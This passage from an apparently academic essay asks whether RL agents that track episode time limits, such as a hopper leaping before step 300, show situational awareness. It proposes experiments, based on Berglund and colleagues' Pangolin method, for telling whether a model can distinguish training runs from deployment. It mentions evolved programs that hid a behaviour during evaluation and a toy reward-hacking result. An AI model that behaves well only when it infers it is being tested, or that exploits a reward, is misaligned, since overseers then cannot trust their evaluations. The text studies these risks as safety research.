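The leap makes sense only if the run stops, but other training choices besides time limits can shape behaviour in this way. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes an option, in Atari games with several lives, to end the episode whenever the agent loses a life. The option is off by default in two popular software libraries, including Gymnasium, and on by default in two others, and it can have a large effect on the agent's score. For example, an agent that loses its first life might still be able to earn 500 points with the rest. If the program treats the loss as a termination, the agent learns that nothing follows it, and should become much more careful. The game is the same whether the option is on or off, so the extra care reflects the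 software around the game.

Counting steps could even help an agent recognise which stage it is in, as Berglund and colleagues' second condition requires. Suppose an agent's training runs always stop at step 300, while its runs in real use have no limit. Up to step 300, the count doesn't help the agent tell which kind of run it is in. At step 301, an agent that knew these facts could be certain that it was in use.

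Random limits weaken the clue but don't remove it. If each step of a training run has a 1 in 300 chance of being the last, about 13.5% of runs continue past step 600. An agent that gets past that step could lower its estimate of the chance that it is in training from 50% at the start to about 12%.

Tracking the episode here provides part of what situational awareness would, which supports the case for continuity. But to locate itself in training, the agent also needs to know that training runs stop and that other runs don't. The clock-reading hopper has only had runs with a time limit, so it has had no chance to learn the difference.

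### Is the limit really a fact about training?

The third step of the argument assumes that the limit belongs to training and not to the hopper's world. For tasks that are time-limited by nature, Pardo and colleagues instead regard the limit as part of the environment. On this view, the hopper's leap is like a runner's lunge at the finishing line, and is not evidence about training.

Suppose two designers run the same program with the same random seed. The first wants a robot that covers as much ground as possible in 300 steps. The second wants one that hops forever, but forgot to bootstrap at the 300-step limit. Their hoppers receive the same observations and rewards and end up with identical policies. If the leap showed knowledge of training in only one case, the difference would lie entirely in what the designers wanted, and the hopper has no access to that.

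A defender of continuity can reply that the limit comes from the program in both cases. But gravity is also a number in the simulator, so every skill the hopper has, including standing up, depends on its training set-up in this sense.

A better reply is that gravity also applies outside training, while the second designer's limit disappears once the robot is in use. So a narrower form of the third step is true, because the second hopper's policy depends on something that holds only in training. It doesn't follow that the hopper can tell that the limit is specific to training.

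Suppose the second designer releases the hopper with its countdown still running, and it throws itself to the ground at step 280 although nothing will stop the run at step 300. This leap is evidence that the hopper has learned when its training runs end but cannot tell that it is no longer in one. A situationally aware agent that wanted as much reward as possible would leap in training and keep running in use.

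### The clock, the self and the kitchen timer

Another objection is that the designer gave the hopper its clock, so the hopper didn't discover anything. This is not very convincing, because what matters is what the agent can do with the information. People also learn the date from calendars, and the grid-world agent worked out the step from its own memory. The objection would also rule out much of the evidence on language models, since *Episodic memory in AI agents* notes that it is unclear how much of a model's apparent awareness comes from its prompt.

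A more serious objection is that the hopper doesn't need to represent itself. It applies the countdown to its own actions, but its observation contains only one body and one clock, so it never has to work out whose clock it is. Brad Pitt's problem arises because he knows facts about many people and has to work out which of them he is. Berglund and colleagues require the same of a model, which has to connect general facts about language models to itself.

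If Brad Pitt, in the amnesia example, sees a clock on the hospital wall and a sign giving the end of visiting hours, he can work out that visitors have twenty minutes left, even though he doesn't know who he is. Similarly, the clock-reading hopper can tell where it is in its run without knowing what kind of thing it is or why the run ends. This is a limited kind of self-location, in time only, and it falls short of Berglund and colleagues' third condition.

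Behaviour that varies with the time left is not enough to show knowledge of training. A kitchen timer would pass the same test as the hopper, since it rings only when the time left reaches zero. Unlike the timer, the hopper learned when to leap, and its leap also depends on its speed and posture. Neither difference shows knowledge of training. An oven that switches off according to both time and temperature also combines two inputs, and an agent can learn to use a countdown without learning where it comes from.

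A similar objection applies to behaviour that varies with testing. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms, small evolving programs that came to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. Selection favoured programs that responded to some feature of the test, though presumably none of them had any concept of a test. A language model that behaves better under evaluation may be doing something just as simple.

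A simple response to a cue is weak evidence of what an agent knows. It still matters when a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave in use, because the cue alone can make the agent behave well only in tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* makes this point, citing Cotra, who argues that even a partial and implicit inference about the context can be enough to change what a system does.

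### Does the behaviour carry over?

The last objection is that an agent that responds to the time limit need not respond to anything else about its training. A hopper that tracks its countdown has learned nothing about its reward function, the other copies of it running in parallel or the updates that follow each batch of runs. The recurrent agent that reproduced gaps between flashes also reproduced durations it had not practised, but these were still in the same task.

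Even a new time limit can make an agent fail. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result for agents that must reach goals at different distances. For any policy that is perfect for every goal up to a certain distance, there is another that acts identically for those goals but chooses wrong actions for goals slightly further away. Performance at short distances therefore puts no limit on how badly an agent can do beyond them, unless the policy has some extra structure. The proof concerns distances, not deadlines, but the same caution applies to a hopper trained with only one time limit.

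Learning to track time probably teaches a simple agent little about whether it is being trained. The hopper earns the same reward within a run whether or not the program updates its network afterwards, so ordinary training gives it no incentive to distinguish a run that will change it from one that won't. It does have an incentive to track time, because the reward it can still earn depends on how many steps are left.

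Language models can also learn about training from text. Berglund and colleagues point out that the text used to train them includes papers and code that describe how people train and test such models. They leave open whether a model gains self-locating knowledge in the same way, since its main training objective is to predict text written by other people, not to make accurate statements about itself. If knowledge of training comes from text and the ability to track time comes from reward, learning to track time may not be a first step towards situational awareness. The two could develop separately and become connected only when an agent uses one to work out the other.

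### Experiments that would show the difference

An experiment could test whether an agent can learn its time limit from experience. A researcher could train a hopper with a memory, but no clock, on series of six runs. Each series would have its own hidden limit between 100 and 500 steps, and the memory would carry over from run to run. The hopper can't predict the limit in the first run, so if it leaps at the right moment from the second run onwards, it has learned the limit from being cut off. Test series with a limit of 700 steps would show whether this ability extends beyond the limits used in training. Success would show that the hopper can learn a property of its set-up, but not that it distinguishes training from anything else.

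Testing the agent in a new environment would show whether it ties the limit to one task or to its situation in general. An agent such as AdA, which trains on many tasks, could train with the same hidden limit in all of them and then play a new game, like the queue of cars, in which risks help only near the end. If it starts taking risks as the usual limit approaches, it is expecting that limit in a game where it has never met one. Some of the new runs should have no limit, so that the researcher can rule out clues within the game.

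The most direct test is to remove the limit when training is over. The result means little if the agent has already practised without one. An agent trained with a blue screen for limited runs and a green screen for unlimited ones would need only to respond to the colour. The researcher should instead use cues that the agent has never seen paired with a change of limit. A hopper would almost certainly fail, since it has no other source of information about what happens outside training.

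A language model might pass, and Berglund and colleagues have developed most of the method. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, then gave them a question for Pangolin without mentioning German. Models failed when the training text repeated the same description of each chatbot. They began to succeed with 300 paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better. The models only partly succeeded in a harder version, where the prompt identified the chatbot only indirectly, for example by the company that made it.

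The same method would work for time limits. The descriptions could state that Pangolin's training runs stop after 40 tool calls and that its runs for customers have no limit. The prompts would not mention a limit and would only hint at who the model is and what the run is for. The table shows what a model that meets all three of Berglund and colleagues' conditions should do on a long task.

| Who the prompt suggests the model is | What the prompt suggests about the run | Expected behaviour |
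|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | Training | Finishes by call 40 |
| Pangolin | Work for a customer | Carries on past call 40 |
| Another chatbot, with no stated limit | Training | Carries on past call 40 |

Comparing the first two rows tests whether the model recognises its stage. Comparing the first and third tests whether it applies the fact to itself and not to every chatbot. A model that only associates training with stopping early would also stop in the third case. The names and limits should vary between tests, and the prompt should identify the model indirectly, because a model told "you are Pangolin" doesn't have to work out which model it is. A failure would be hard to interpret, since the model may know the facts but be unable to count its calls or combine two documents.

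Berglund and colleagues also ran an experiment linking such descriptions to reinforcement learning. They trained a language model with a reward between 0 and 1 for positive film reviews, plus a hidden bonus of 10 for writing in German. Only some versions of the model had first read that Pangolin speaks German. The researchers describe the outcome as a toy version of reward hacking, in which the description helped the model exploit the reward. This is closer to knowledge of training than anything the hopper does, because a fact from text affected how the model earned reward. But the prompts named Pangolin, so the model did not have to work out who it was.

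None of these designs yet distinguishes a model that detects the limit from one that detects that it is in training. If training runs always have a limit and other runs never do, a model could respond to the limit alone. A researcher would need to test training runs and customers' runs, each with and without a limit. The researcher would also need to measure another choice that should differ in training, such as whether the model works on an answer that earns reward but is of no use to a customer. If that choice changes with the hints about training but not with the limit alone, the model is responding to more than the time it has left.
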